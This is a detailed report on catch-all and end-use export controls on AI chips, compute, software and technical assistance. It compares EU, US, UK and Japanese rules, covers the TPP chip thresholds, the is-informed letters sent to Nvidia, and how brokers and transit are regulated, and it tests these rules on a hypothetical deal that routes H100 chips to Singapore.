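# Catch-all and technical-assistance export controls on AI chips, computing power and model technology

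## What are catch-all controls, and why are control lists not enough?

Export controls are laws that govern what may leave a country and who may receive it. Most rely on a control list, an official list of goods, software and technology that need a licence because of their technical characteristics. A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item because of how the buyer intends to use it or who the buyer is. Lawyers also call this an end-use control. For example, an exporter can send an ordinary industrial pump to a foreign dairy without a licence, but needs one if it knows the pump is for a nerve gas plant.

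Governments first wrote such rules to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Since 2022 the United States has also used them to restrict the building of supercomputers in China. This raises the question of how far the rules can extend to AI chips, computing power rented over a network, trained AI models, and the engineers who make them run.

Export controls mostly affect trade in dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. EU member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3% of the EU's total goods exports, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

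### Lists and licences

The main US list for dual-use items is the Commerce Control List. It is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The EU's list is Annex I to its 2021 dual-use regulation, and the 2025 version takes up most of a 251-page document. Both lists sort items into ten categories and give each entry a five-character code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) in the US. In the code 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. Software entries have a D in place of the A, and technology entries have an E.

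Most entries consist largely of numbers. For example, entry 3A225 in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) covers frequency changers, which control the speed of motors, including those in textile machinery and in the centrifuges that enrich uranium. A frequency changer is on the list if it delivers at least 40 volt-amperes of multiphase power, operates at 600 hertz or more and holds its frequency to better than 0.2%. An exporter or customs officer can check this on a data sheet. But a device with a maximum of 590 hertz falls outside the entry, whoever is buying it.

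A licence is the government's permission to export a particular item, in a set quantity, to a particular recipient for a particular use. The authority can refuse it or attach conditions. News reports often confuse whether an export needs a licence with how likely it is to get one. Items on the US control list need a licence only for some destinations, and BIS judges applications under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. Annex I items need an authorisation for every destination outside the EU, though standing general authorisations cover many routine sales to close allies.

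In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the review of licence applications for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The chips stayed on the control list and still needed a licence. Applicants also had to meet conditions, including independent testing of the chips in a US laboratory and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half of what American customers had received. The presumption of denial remained for companies elsewhere with a Chinese parent.

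### Which AI chips are on the lists

Both lists measure AI chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second at its peak. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C), and these operations make up nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS equals the teraflops (trillions of operations a second) listed on a data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

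The version of Nvidia's H100 for large servers performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, but because those numbers are half as long, the TPP is the same.

The rules count only dense calculations. Nvidia also advertises a figure about twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. An H100 falls under the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set for case-by-case review in January 2026, but it would score more than 31,000 if the rules used the sparse figure.

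The US thresholds below took effect on 17 November 2023, and the EU ones on 15 November 2025. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers getting round the TPP limit with a larger number of small, efficient chips.

| Entry | Covers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US 3A090.a | Chips | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
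| US 3A090.b | Less powerful chips | TPP from 2,400 to under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to under 5.92 |
| US 4A090 | Computers and assemblies | Any that contain a 3A090 chip |
| EU 3A501.a.16 | Chips | TPP of 6,000 or more |
| EU 4A507 | Computers and assemblies | Any that contain a 3A501.a.16 chip |

An H100 is far over the line on both lists. A chip with a TPP of 5,000 is on the American list and misses the European one. (Anyone who checks the EU text will find a worked example in which 300 teraflops at 16 bits reaches 6,000. It comes to 4,800, the US threshold, which suggests that someone adapted the American note and missed a number.)

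The EU has since updated its list again. On 14 September 2026 the Commission announced additions that include advanced computing chips with one or more digital processing units, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The new annex appeared on 19 November and took effect the next day. *Check your material master*, a guide from the German trade-software company AEB, describes the change to entry 3A501 as an expansion of the list of integrated circuits. The 6,000 threshold comes from the 2025 annex, so a firm classifying a chip near it must now check the new text. Only a very large rise in the threshold would make a difference for an H100, and nothing in the announcement suggests one.

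### Why lists fall behind

A list entry describes the technology its drafters knew. For more than a decade, for example, governments rated computers for export by a formula named Composite Theoretical Performance. In December 2005 they agreed to replace it with Adjusted Peak Performance, which the United States put into its rules the following April (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The newer formula counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. That suited weapons simulation and weather forecasting, but AI developers train their models mostly using 16-bit or shorter numbers, and an H100 performs about fifteen times as many 16-bit operations a second as 64-bit ones. A list that relied on this formula alone would leave out the operations AI developers use most. The EU annex still uses Adjusted Peak Performance for computers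 in general, next to the separate TPP entries.

Manufacturers can also legally design chips to stay under the threshold. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) first listed AI chips, but only those that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which matched the 16-bit speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) took a year to rewrite the entry around TPP and performance density, with no test for links.

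Industry commenters on the 2022 rule wanted regulators to move more slowly, with more consultation beforehand and a longer delay before new entries took effect. BIS accepted that longer delays ease confusion, but answered that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to stockpile the parts it was trying to withhold. This problem is hard to avoid in a system that depends on public thresholds, because every buyer can see from a published entry what to order before the control takes effect.

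Control lists also depend on agreement between countries. Controlling a chip does little if a neighbouring country sells it freely, so governments try to write their lists together. The main forum for dual-use goods and conventional arms is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 participating states. These include the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Russia, but not China, Singapore or Malaysia. The members agree on common lists and each then puts them into its own law, as the arrangement is not a treaty. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a new entry.

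Russia has been that member since 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, recounts how Russian vetoes held up changes to the Wassenaar lists and how several EU states responded with national lists. Finland's list covers graphics and tensor processing units, the kinds of chip that do most AI training, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). EU law allows, but does not oblige, member states to require a licence for items on another member's national list. The EU's 2026 update still carried over decisions that Wassenaar members had reached in 2025, but changes covering the most contested technologies are the most likely to be blocked.

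The EU eventually controlled items that the international regimes had not unanimously agreed on, as *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains. In May 2025 all its member states told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments to control additional items, and the Commission added those items to Annex I. They included AI chips, whose entry took effect in November 2025, about three years after the American one.

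### From weapons programmes to catch-all rules

Governments introduced catch-all controls because control lists had failed to stop Western companies from supplying chemical weapons programmes in Libya and Iraq during the 1980s. Much of the plant and materials supplied was ordinary industrial equipment that no list covered. In December 1990 the United States launched its Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which required exporters to get a licence for any item, listed or not, that they knew was going to a chemical weapons, biological weapons or missile project. A similar rule for nuclear uses already existed. The initiative also restricted the help that Americans could personally give to such projects. The EU's first common dual-use regulation, in 1994, also contained a catch-all clause.

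UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, requires every state to set up effective domestic controls of this sort against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles or other means of delivering them. The resolution also covers transit, brokering, services such as financing and transport, and checks on end users. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2021/821* (2021), which has governed dual-use trade in the EU since September 2021, cites the resolution in its opening recitals as one of the grounds for its rules.

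Resolution 1540 binds Singapore, Malaysia and the Netherlands equally, but it deals with weapons of mass destruction, and no comparable resolution deals with AI or computing power. A government that wants to stop an unlisted item from reaching a foreign AI laboratory must either show a link to such weapons or rely on wider rules of its own. The United States relied on wider rules in October 2022, when BIS issued its chip listing together with an end-use control on items for supercomputers in China.

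Catch-all rules are harder to apply than lists because the exporter has to judge the customer as well as the product, and may allow a prohibited sale or refuse a lawful one. One commenter told BIS that companies without specialist staff would either break the 2022 rules unknowingly or "over-comply" and turn down lawful business. BIS did not accept that only a handful of experts could follow the rules, though it did simplify the chip entry. The difficulty of judging customers is a fair reason to use lists for whatever can be described in numbers and catch-alls for the rest.

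### Beyond the ordinary export

The simplest case in export law is a company sending a listed product from its own country to a buyer abroad. Modern rules extend beyond that case in four ways.

Catch-all controls mainly cover unlisted items. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that under US law, an item of American origin that is not on the Commerce Control List is still subject to the EAR's rules on end uses and end users. Those rules can also apply to a listed item when the listing alone requires no licence for the destination country. Many AI-related items are unlisted, including most software, data-centre cooling and power equipment, chips just under the thresholds, and model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves), which were on the US list only briefly.

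Brokering means arranging or negotiating a sale between other countries without exporting the item oneself. A trader in Rotterdam who matches a seller in one Asian country with a buyer in another exports nothing from the Netherlands, so a law that applied only to exporters would not cover the trader.

Transit is the passage of foreign goods through a territory on their way to somewhere else. The transit country neither made nor sold the goods, but it may be the last place where anyone can stop them. Transit ports are also convenient for diversion, which is the movement of an item to a user, use or place other than the one declared or licensed.

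Technical assistance is help such as repair, development, training or advice, whether or not any item is shipped. An engineer who travels abroad without any equipment may contribute more to a weapons project than a shipment of parts would.

The EU's 2021 regulation covers these matters in separate articles and lets member states go further on each, so a Dutch broker and a German one can face different rules. The European Commission has to publish a country-by-country account of which states have gone further, most recently in its *Information Note* (2026).

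### A deal to try the rules on

Suppose a broker in the Netherlands arranges for a seller outside the EU to sell 1,000 H100 chips to a cloud company in Singapore. The sale includes cluster-management software, which divides work among the chips and restarts failed jobs. This software is not on any control list. The shipment goes through a port in Malaysia, and a British engineer travels to Singapore to install and tune the cluster. The cloud company then rents the cluster to an AI laboratory in Shanghai, whose researchers log in from their own offices, so no chips enter China.

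Each chip has a TPP of about 15,800 and is on both the US and EU lists. Yet the broker exports nothing from the Netherlands, the Malaysian port handles other people's goods, the engineer supplies only skill, and the laboratory receives no goods. It is also unclear what any of them knows about the laboratory's work or about who is behind it, and catch-all rules depend heavily on that knowledge.

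## What must an exporter know or be told before an unlisted item needs a licence?

The cluster-management software in the Singapore deal is on no control list, so whether it needs a licence depends on the facts of the deal rather than the software's technical specifications. Export laws sort these facts into four parts. First, the law must cover the item. Second, the item must be intended for a use or user that the rule names. Third, some rules apply only to certain destination countries, though rules against weapons of mass destruction generally apply everywhere. Fourth, under most of these rules, the government must have told the exporter of the danger, or the exporter must know of it or, in some countries, merely suspect it.

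Governments agree fairly well on export controls for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons uses, but they differ on conventional military uses, which countries to worry about, and how much an exporter must know before needing a licence.

### Told, aware or suspicious: the EU test

Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* is the general catch-all for all 27 EU member states and covers any dual-use item not listed in Annex I. Exporting includes sending software by e-mail or putting it where people outside the EU can download it. BAFA, the German licensing office, warns in its guide for exporters that giving such access counts as an export even if nobody ever logs in.

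The article names three kinds of use:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them, in any country;
- a military end-use, if the purchasing country or the country of destination is under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that left a member state without the required authorisation, or in breach of one.

"Military end-use" is narrower here than in ordinary speech. It covers building an item into a weapon or other listed military product. It also covers production, test or analytical equipment for developing, making or maintaining such products, and unfinished goods for an arms factory. It does not cover office computers for an army headquarters.

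A chip that steers a military drone is plainly built into a military item. For a chip in a data centre where engineers simulate the drone's flight, a lawyer would have to argue that the data centre is "analytical equipment". That argument is plausible, but it is much weaker for a general-purpose language model that officers later use to draft reports.

The exporter's duties depend on what it has been told and what it knows. If the authority informs the exporter that the items "are or may be intended" for one of the three uses, the exporter needs a licence, whatever it thinks of the evidence. BAFA informs exporters by individual letter about a specific planned export.

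An exporter that is aware of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. In Germany the exporter should do this by filing a formal licence application, and may not ship until BAFA has decided. This duty applies only if the exporter is aware that the items *are* intended for the use, while the authority can issue an official notice if they *may* be.

BAFA's 2021 leaflet *Die neue EU-Dual-Use-Verordnung* interprets "aware" as positive knowledge, equivalent to direct intent in criminal law. An exporter that only thinks a weapons use is possible, or is negligently ignorant of one, does not meet this standard. But an exporter also counts as aware if it knows of sources from which it could easily have learned the truth, so leaving an incriminating e-mail unopened is no defence. The leaflet is not binding, and a court could interpret the word differently.

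Member states may also require a licence when an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" one of the three uses. Fifteen have done so, according to the European Commission's May 2026 compilation, including Italy, Sweden, Finland, Austria and Ireland. Belgium has done so only in Flanders and Wallonia. The other eleven, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, have not.

If a buyer of unlisted laboratory equipment gives a freight company as its address and cannot explain how it will use the goods, a Swedish exporter that suspects a chemical weapons project must apply for a licence. A Dutch or German exporter with the same suspicion has no duty under Article 4 until it knows more or hears from its government. This difference is odd in a single market, and it gives careful Dutch and German companies little reason to investigate further, apart from the risk that a court finds they could easily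 have learned the facts.

German exporters can ask BAFA in advance for a *Nullbescheid*, a binding ruling that a particular export is neither prohibited nor in need of a licence. The applicant must supply the order documents, technical papers and a statement of end use, and the ruling does not cover a second, identical shipment. BAFA also issues a separate certificate, which confirms only that a product is on no control list. This is little help to an exporter worried about a catch-all, because BAFA does not examine the product's use when issuing it.

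### Is China under an arms embargo?

The most important words in Article 4 for AI exports may be "subject to an arms embargo". The EU says it has had an embargo on arms trade with China since 1989, but whether this embargo counts for Article 4 is a separate question.

The regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a decision or common position of the Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. China is under no UN or OSCE arms embargo. The EU measure is a declaration that heads of government adopted as the European Council in Madrid on 27 June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square. The European Council is a different body from the Council, where ministers meet, and common positions did not exist as a legal instrument until the Maastricht Treaty took effect in 1993. The EU Sanctions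 Map, the official online register, describes the measure as a political declaration and lists no legal act for it.

The declaration is short. Richard Grimmett, testifying to the US Senate about proposals to lift the embargo, noted that it appeared alongside measures such as suspending high-level contacts and extending Chinese students' visas.

On the literal wording, then, China is not under an arms embargo for the purposes of Article 4. I think this is the better reading, because the definition is a closed list and companies can face penalties under it. The argument for a wider reading is that the military limb exists to stop unlisted goods from supplying arms industries that the EU refuses to supply directly, and the EU has refused to arm China for decades. On the literal reading, an EU exporter of unlisted items to a Chinese maker of conventional weapons would need a licence under Article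 4 only if another limb applied, or if its own government read the embargo more widely.

Governments remain free to do that. The Government Offices of Sweden's *Sanctions against China* describes the embargo as political, not legally binding, and open to each member state to interpret under its own laws. Sweden applies it through national legislation. Latvia relies on the EU's 2008 common position on military exports and a 2010 national regulation, according to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ieroču tirdzniecības aizliegums*. The common position does not fix the defect in the 1989 declaration, because it sets criteria for judging arms exports to every country and does not itself impose an embargo on China.

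These national arrangements concern weapons and do not settle whether an unlisted computer part needs a licence. GRIP's *China*, an entry in a Belgian research group's embargo database, finds that member states have never agreed on the embargo's scope or applied it evenly. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Madrid Declaration of June 27, 1989 (English Text)* argues that no European government can effectively use the embargo to prevent arms sales. That is a fair description of the declaration on its own, but each government can still refuse a licence for weapons under its own law.

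The weapons-of-mass-destruction limb applies whether or not the destination is under embargo. If an exporter knows that unlisted software will help design a nuclear-capable missile in China, it must notify its authority.

### What member states can add

A government that finds Article 4 too narrow can use Article 9 to prohibit exports of unlisted items, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. Nineteen member states reported such measures in the European Commission's compilation. That figure covers both existing lists of controlled items, such as Germany's, and powers to impose a control by government or administrative order, such as those reported by Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Denmark.

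Germany's list under Article 9 covers quantum computers with 34 or more working qubits if they meet set error limits, certain etching machines for chip factories, and the know-how for making transistors with a gate on all sides, which the most advanced chips use. Exporters need a licence to export these to any destination outside the EU and a group of close allies, and no one has to prove a military use. The government justifies the controls in the Bundestag's *Einundzwanzigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (2024) on the grounds that many new technologies serve both civilian and military purposes and have developed very quickly in recent years. This is a return to lists, made nationally, and like other lists it covers only what it names. These chip and quantum entries do not include software for managing an AI cluster.

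Article 10 lets a member state require a licence for an item on another member state's national list. Before the Dutch authority can do this for an item on the German list, for example, it must inform the exporter that the item is or may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. An exporter that suspects or even knows of such a use has no duty to report it under this article. As *Die neue EU-Dual-Use-Verordnung* explains, exporters therefore need not study other countries' lists, but they should expect that they may receive a letter.

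### The American rules

US law, like EU law, starts with the item, but its controls reach further abroad. The EAR apply to goods, software and technology in the United States, to American items anywhere in the world, and to some foreign products that contain American parts or rely on American technology. An item subject to the EAR but not listed on the Commerce Control List is called EAR99. The EAR generally do not apply to software that its maker has published for anyone to download.

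The end-use and end-user rules are in part 744. The main ones, as they stood at the end of 2025, were these.

| Section | Use or user | Where | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2 to 744.4 | Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons uses | Worldwide, with some exceptions | Any item subject to the EAR |
| 744.11 | Companies and institutions on the Entity List | Wherever the list entry applies | Usually any item subject to the EAR |
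| 744.21 | Military uses and users | China, Russia and several other countries | For China, only items named in a supplement |
| 744.22 | Military-intelligence uses and users | China, Russia and several other countries | Any item subject to the EAR |
| 744.23 | Supercomputers, and certain chip and chip-equipment production | Macau and the D:5 countries, those under a US arms embargo | For supercomputers, specified chips, computers and components |

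The D:5 group names China, which settles the question that the EU leaves open. The American definition of military use is also wider, covering anything that supports the operation, maintenance or production of military items. Military users include the armed forces, national police and state intelligence bodies.

For China, the military rule has since 2020 covered a set of modestly sensitive products that otherwise need no licence, such as many ordinary chips, computers and encryption programs, but it does not cover EAR99 items. BIS proposed in July 2024 to extend the rule to everything subject to the EAR, but had not done so by the end of 2025. An American company could therefore lawfully sell EAR99 software to a Chinese arms maker that was on no list, provided the use did not involve military intelligence, weapons of mass destruction or another prohibited purpose.

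The supercomputer rule, in force since October 2022, uses the EAR's definition of a supercomputer, which is a machine that can theoretically perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so about 1,500 of them would cross the 64-bit threshold. Like Adjusted Peak Performance, this definition leaves out the 16-bit operations that AI training mostly uses.

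Most of these rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge", which in the EAR covers both positive knowledge and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning the facts. By contrast, an exporter that sells to a company on the Entity List without a licence breaks the rule even if it never checked the list. Searching the list by name, however, will not show which unlisted firms a listed company owns.

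BIS publishes a list of warning signs, or "red flags", such as a customer refusing installation and training for a complicated product, ordering equipment that does not fit its business, or naming a freight forwarder as the final destination. An exporter that sees a red flag has to inquire, and if it cannot resolve the doubt, it should hold the shipment or take the matter to BIS. If it sees no red flags, it can generally rely on what the customer says. The American standard therefore probably covers more cases than BAFA's reading of "aware", under which thinking something possible is not enough. It covers fewer than the suspicion rule in Sweden or Italy, at least on paper. "High probability" is not defined as a percentage, so a company's lawyers and a prosecutor may set the threshold differently.

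An EU exporter that becomes aware of a prohibited use asks its authority whether it needs a licence, but an American exporter with knowledge of such a use already needs one and violates the rules by shipping without it.

### How Britain and Japan dealt with China

Britain kept the EU's older dual-use law, *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), when it left the EU, with the Secretary of State replacing the member states' authorities. On 19 May 2022 the government added China to the destinations covered by its military end-use control, which removed any need to interpret the Madrid declaration.

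It also widened the definition of military end-use to include use by the armed forces, police, security services or intelligence services of those destinations, so even an office computer for an army headquarters can now be covered. To limit the burden on ordinary trade, ministers said they would apply the wider definition only by informing the exporter. Companies therefore do not have to work out for themselves which sales to, for example, a Chinese police force need a licence under it. For weapons of mass destruction, by contrast, a British exporter needs a licence if it has been told, is aware or suspects that an item is or may be intended for use in such weapons.

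Japan acted later and required companies to do more of the checking. Under its catch-all for conventional weapons, an exporter's own knowledge used to trigger the licence requirement only for countries under a UN arms embargo. China is not under one, so a company exporting there needed a licence only if the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry had notified it. Since a reform took effect on 9 October 2025, exporters of a specified group of sensitive but unlisted products must check for themselves whether the goods will help develop, make or use conventional weapons. The old system of official notice remains for other products. The ministry can now also notify exporters that they need a licence for shipments to Japan's most trusted partner countries, in case a buyer there is a front for someone elsewhere.

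| Law | Is China covered for conventional military uses? | What triggers the licence |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | Not on the literal wording; states may take a wider view | Official notice, or a decision after the exporter reports; suspicion in 15 states and parts of Belgium |
| US, section 744.21 | Yes, for the items in the supplement | The exporter's knowledge, or official notice |
| UK military end-use control | Yes, since May 2022 | Official notice for the wider definition; awareness also matters for the older, narrower uses |
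| Japan, conventional weapons catch-all | Yes | Official notice; since October 2025 also the exporter's knowledge, for specified products |

Of the four, the British approach seems the best fit for broad military uses. It names the country and leaves the hardest judgements to officials, who may have intelligence that a salesperson lacks. However, no licence is required until an official notices the sale.

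### Letters that create a licence requirement

The United States has used official notices more aggressively than anyone else for AI chips. BIS can send a company an is-informed letter saying that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. Most sections of part 744 contain a clause allowing this. BIS only has to show that it sees an unacceptable risk of a prohibited use, or of diversion to one, not that the company knows of such a use. It can give notice orally if written notice follows within two working days.

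On 26 August 2022 Nvidia learned in this way that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. The stated concern was that the chips might be used by, or diverted to, the military. The letter also covered future Nvidia chips that matched the A100 in both computing speed and links to other chips. BIS used the same two criteria in its public chip listing on 7 October. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of expected sales that quarter were at risk. AMD reported a similar requirement for its MI250 chip.

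The H20 case was harder on the company, because Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the public rules. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, just under the lowest relevant threshold of 2,400. Its performance density is about 2.9, also below the relevant threshold. But the public entry had no test for memory. The H20 can move 4 terabytes of data a second to and from its memory, more than the H100, which makes it good at running trained models.

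On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China and the other D:5 countries, and for companies with headquarters or a parent there. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. This time the government's reason was the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia first announced charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, but booked $4.5 billion after reusing some materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. The government began granting licences in August 2025.

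Critics object that such letters are secret and unequal. BIS need not publish them, and the public learned of Nvidia's because a listed company has to tell its shareholders about a multibillion-dollar loss. A private company could receive the same letter without disclosing it. A letter also binds only those who receive it. AMD disclosed in April 2025 that its MI308 chip needed a licence too, so BIS had not left Nvidia's main American competitor free to take its market. But a reseller with H20s in stock and no letter could keep selling them, unless it knew of a prohibited use.

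A government also faces few obstacles to using letters as leverage in negotiations. In May 2025 BIS sent letters restricting sales to China by the leading makers of chip-design software. It withdrew them on 2 July, during a trade truce with China, without publicly explaining how the security risk had changed in six weeks. Companies have few ways to challenge such letters in court because Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual administrative procedure law.

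The argument for letters is that they are fast. A letter takes effect before most customers know about it, so they have no time to stockpile. Officials can also use a letter to stop exports of a specific chip while they work out how to define the whole class in numbers.

These arguments support a short-lived letter much better than an indefinite one. In 2022 the letters came six weeks before a public rule that applied to everyone, so the surprise was preserved and the secrecy was brief. No public rule containing the memory test applied to the H20 followed in the spring or summer of 2025, so other chip designers had to infer the limit from Nvidia's filings. Letters that expired after, say, 90 days unless BIS published a general rule would keep most of the benefit.

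The EU partly addresses the inequality, but not the secrecy. A member state that imposes a licence requirement under Article 4 must normally tell the others about the items and end users concerned. If a state has refused a licence, any other state must consult it before licensing an essentially identical deal, and the state that refused has ten working days to reply. The other state can still approve the sale, but it must explain why. These rules make an exporter less likely to lose an order to a competitor in another member state merely because one government was better informed.

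### The unlisted software in the Singapore deal

Under EU law, whether the cluster-management software is controlled depends first on who sends it and from where. If the seller of the chips transmits it from outside the EU, there is no EU export, whatever the Dutch broker does. If a Dutch software company instead puts it online for the cloud company in Singapore, that is an export of a dual-use item, and Article 4 can apply.

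The Dutch company probably does not need a licence, because training commercial AI models is not one of the three uses. The military-use condition would not be met even if China counted as embargoed, because Singapore is both the purchasing country and the destination, and it is under no arms embargo. If the company only suspects one of the listed uses, it has no duty to act, because the Netherlands has not adopted the suspicion rule. An Italian supplier could have a duty based on suspicion, but it would need grounds for suspecting one of those uses, and a Chinese customer for computing power is not enough. If the Dutch company learns that the laboratory will use the cluster to design a nuclear-capable missile, it must notify the Dutch authority. The authority can also tell the company by letter that it needs a licence, without waiting for a notification, but it would need to point to a use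 that Article 4 covers or create a national control under Article 9.

If the software is American and unpublished, it is EAR99 and stays subject to US law wherever it goes. The control list does not require a licence to send it to Singapore. The supercomputer rule does not apply because the machine is in Singapore, and at 1,000 chips it is below the size limit anyway. The military rule would not cover EAR99 software even if it were going to China.

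The weapons rules, the military-intelligence rule and the Entity List could each still require a licence, depending on the facts about the Shanghai laboratory. BIS said in May 2025 that training an AI model can count as support for weapons or military-intelligence uses. If the laboratory is on the Entity List, the need for a licence may depend on whether a customer who only logs in is an end user of software installed in another country. If the laboratory is an ordinary commercial developer and BIS has sent no letter, the American supplier can send the software without a licence.

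## How do the rules reach brokers, shippers and countries that goods pass through?

Most export laws apply to whoever sends an item out of the country that made the law. The seller names a buyer and a destination on the forms, and the licensing authority assesses them. If a broker elsewhere has put a harmless-looking trading company between the seller and the real customer, the seller may honestly name that company as the buyer, and the authority may approve the sale. The broker knows who the real customer is, but most export laws don't cover the broker, who hasn't exported anything.

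In October 2003 American and European officials diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and found centrifuge parts that the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was sending to Libya's nuclear weapons programme. A Malaysian engineering company had made the parts for one of Khan's associates, a businessman based in Dubai, and shipped them there. Malaysian police cleared the company, which said it believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 a few months after the seizure, and Malaysia passed its own law on brokering and transit in 2010.

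It can also be hard to tell from an invoice where AI chips were shipped. In Nvidia's financial year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2%. Nvidia said customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing. This is a normal business practice, but it means the chips often can't be inspected in the country named on the invoice.

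### Brokers and transit in the EU

Article 6 of the EU's 2021 regulation covers anyone who, from EU territory, brokers dual-use items between two countries outside the EU, including a trader who buys goods in one of them to sell in the other. It does not cover people who provide only transport, finance, insurance or advertising.

A broker needs an authorisation if the authority has told it that items listed in Annex I are or may be intended for one of the three uses in Article 4. A broker that is aware of such a use must notify the authority, as an exporter must. Before 2021 the default rule covered only weapons of mass destruction.

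Brokers therefore have a much lighter burden than exporters. A Dutch company that ships a single H100 from Rotterdam to Singapore needs an authorisation because the chip is on the list. A Dutch broker who arranges the sale of 1,000 H100s from Taiwan to Singapore needs one only if the broker knows, or the government has said, that the chips are for a dangerous use.

Article 7 covers transit, such as when a container is moved between ships in a free zone or stays aboard during a port call. No one has to apply for authorisation in advance. The authority of the country where the goods are can prohibit the transit of listed items that are or may be intended for one of the same three uses, or can first require an authorisation for that shipment. This requirement normally falls on the person who has the contract with the foreign buyer and controls the dispatch. If that person is outside the EU,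 the authority can impose it on whoever filed the customs declaration or on the carrier, even if the carrier has no duties under Article 6.

By default neither article covers unlisted items, though member states may extend both to them. The case for leaving these items out is strongest for transit. Rotterdam handles almost 14 million standard containers a year, and a customs officer there has no contract or customer file for most of them. The officer can compare a listed item with its entry on the control list, but has to know how an unlisted item will be used, which usually requires a tip from an intelligence service. Brokers, however, negotiate with the customer and often know more about the deal than the manufacturer does, so the EU's reasons for caution about ports do not justify leaving out brokers of unlisted goods.

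EU governments regulate brokers differently and report their choices to the European Commission. Germany has strict rules for brokers of weapons but applies only the default EU rules to brokers of dual-use items. Finnish law has long gone further and lets the foreign ministry require a licence for brokering unlisted items too. If a broker in Finland arranged for ordinary vacuum pumps to go from Turkey to a missile factory in a third country, an official letter would be enough to make the deal subject to a licence. If the broker were in Germany, the government would have to use its general power to block an individual transaction, and such an order lapses after six months unless a regulation replaces it.

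### American law follows the item

Under US rules, an item subject to the EAR generally stays subject to them wherever it goes and whoever owns it. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, as when a Malaysian reseller ships an American server to Vietnam. A change in who uses it, or what for, within one foreign country is an in-country transfer, as when the reseller sells the server to another firm in Malaysia. Both may need a licence from BIS, even if no American takes part.

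This also applies to many chips that have never been in the United States. A factory in Taiwan makes the H100, but the EAR's foreign direct product rules extend US law to items made abroad with certain American technology or equipment. The rule for advanced chips covers destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote other parts of the chip controls in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

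Under the EAR, an item that passes through one country on its way to another counts as an export to the country of final destination. A seller who ships chips to Shanghai through a Malaysian port therefore needs a licence for China, even if the paperwork gives the port's address.

One weakness is that BIS has no police powers in Kuala Lumpur or Dubai. It relies on local cooperation and on most technology companies needing American suppliers. A firm that BIS adds to the Entity List loses lawful access to most American technology, which is a serious threat to a cloud company but less so to a shell company set up for one deal.

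### General Prohibition Ten and Huawei's chips

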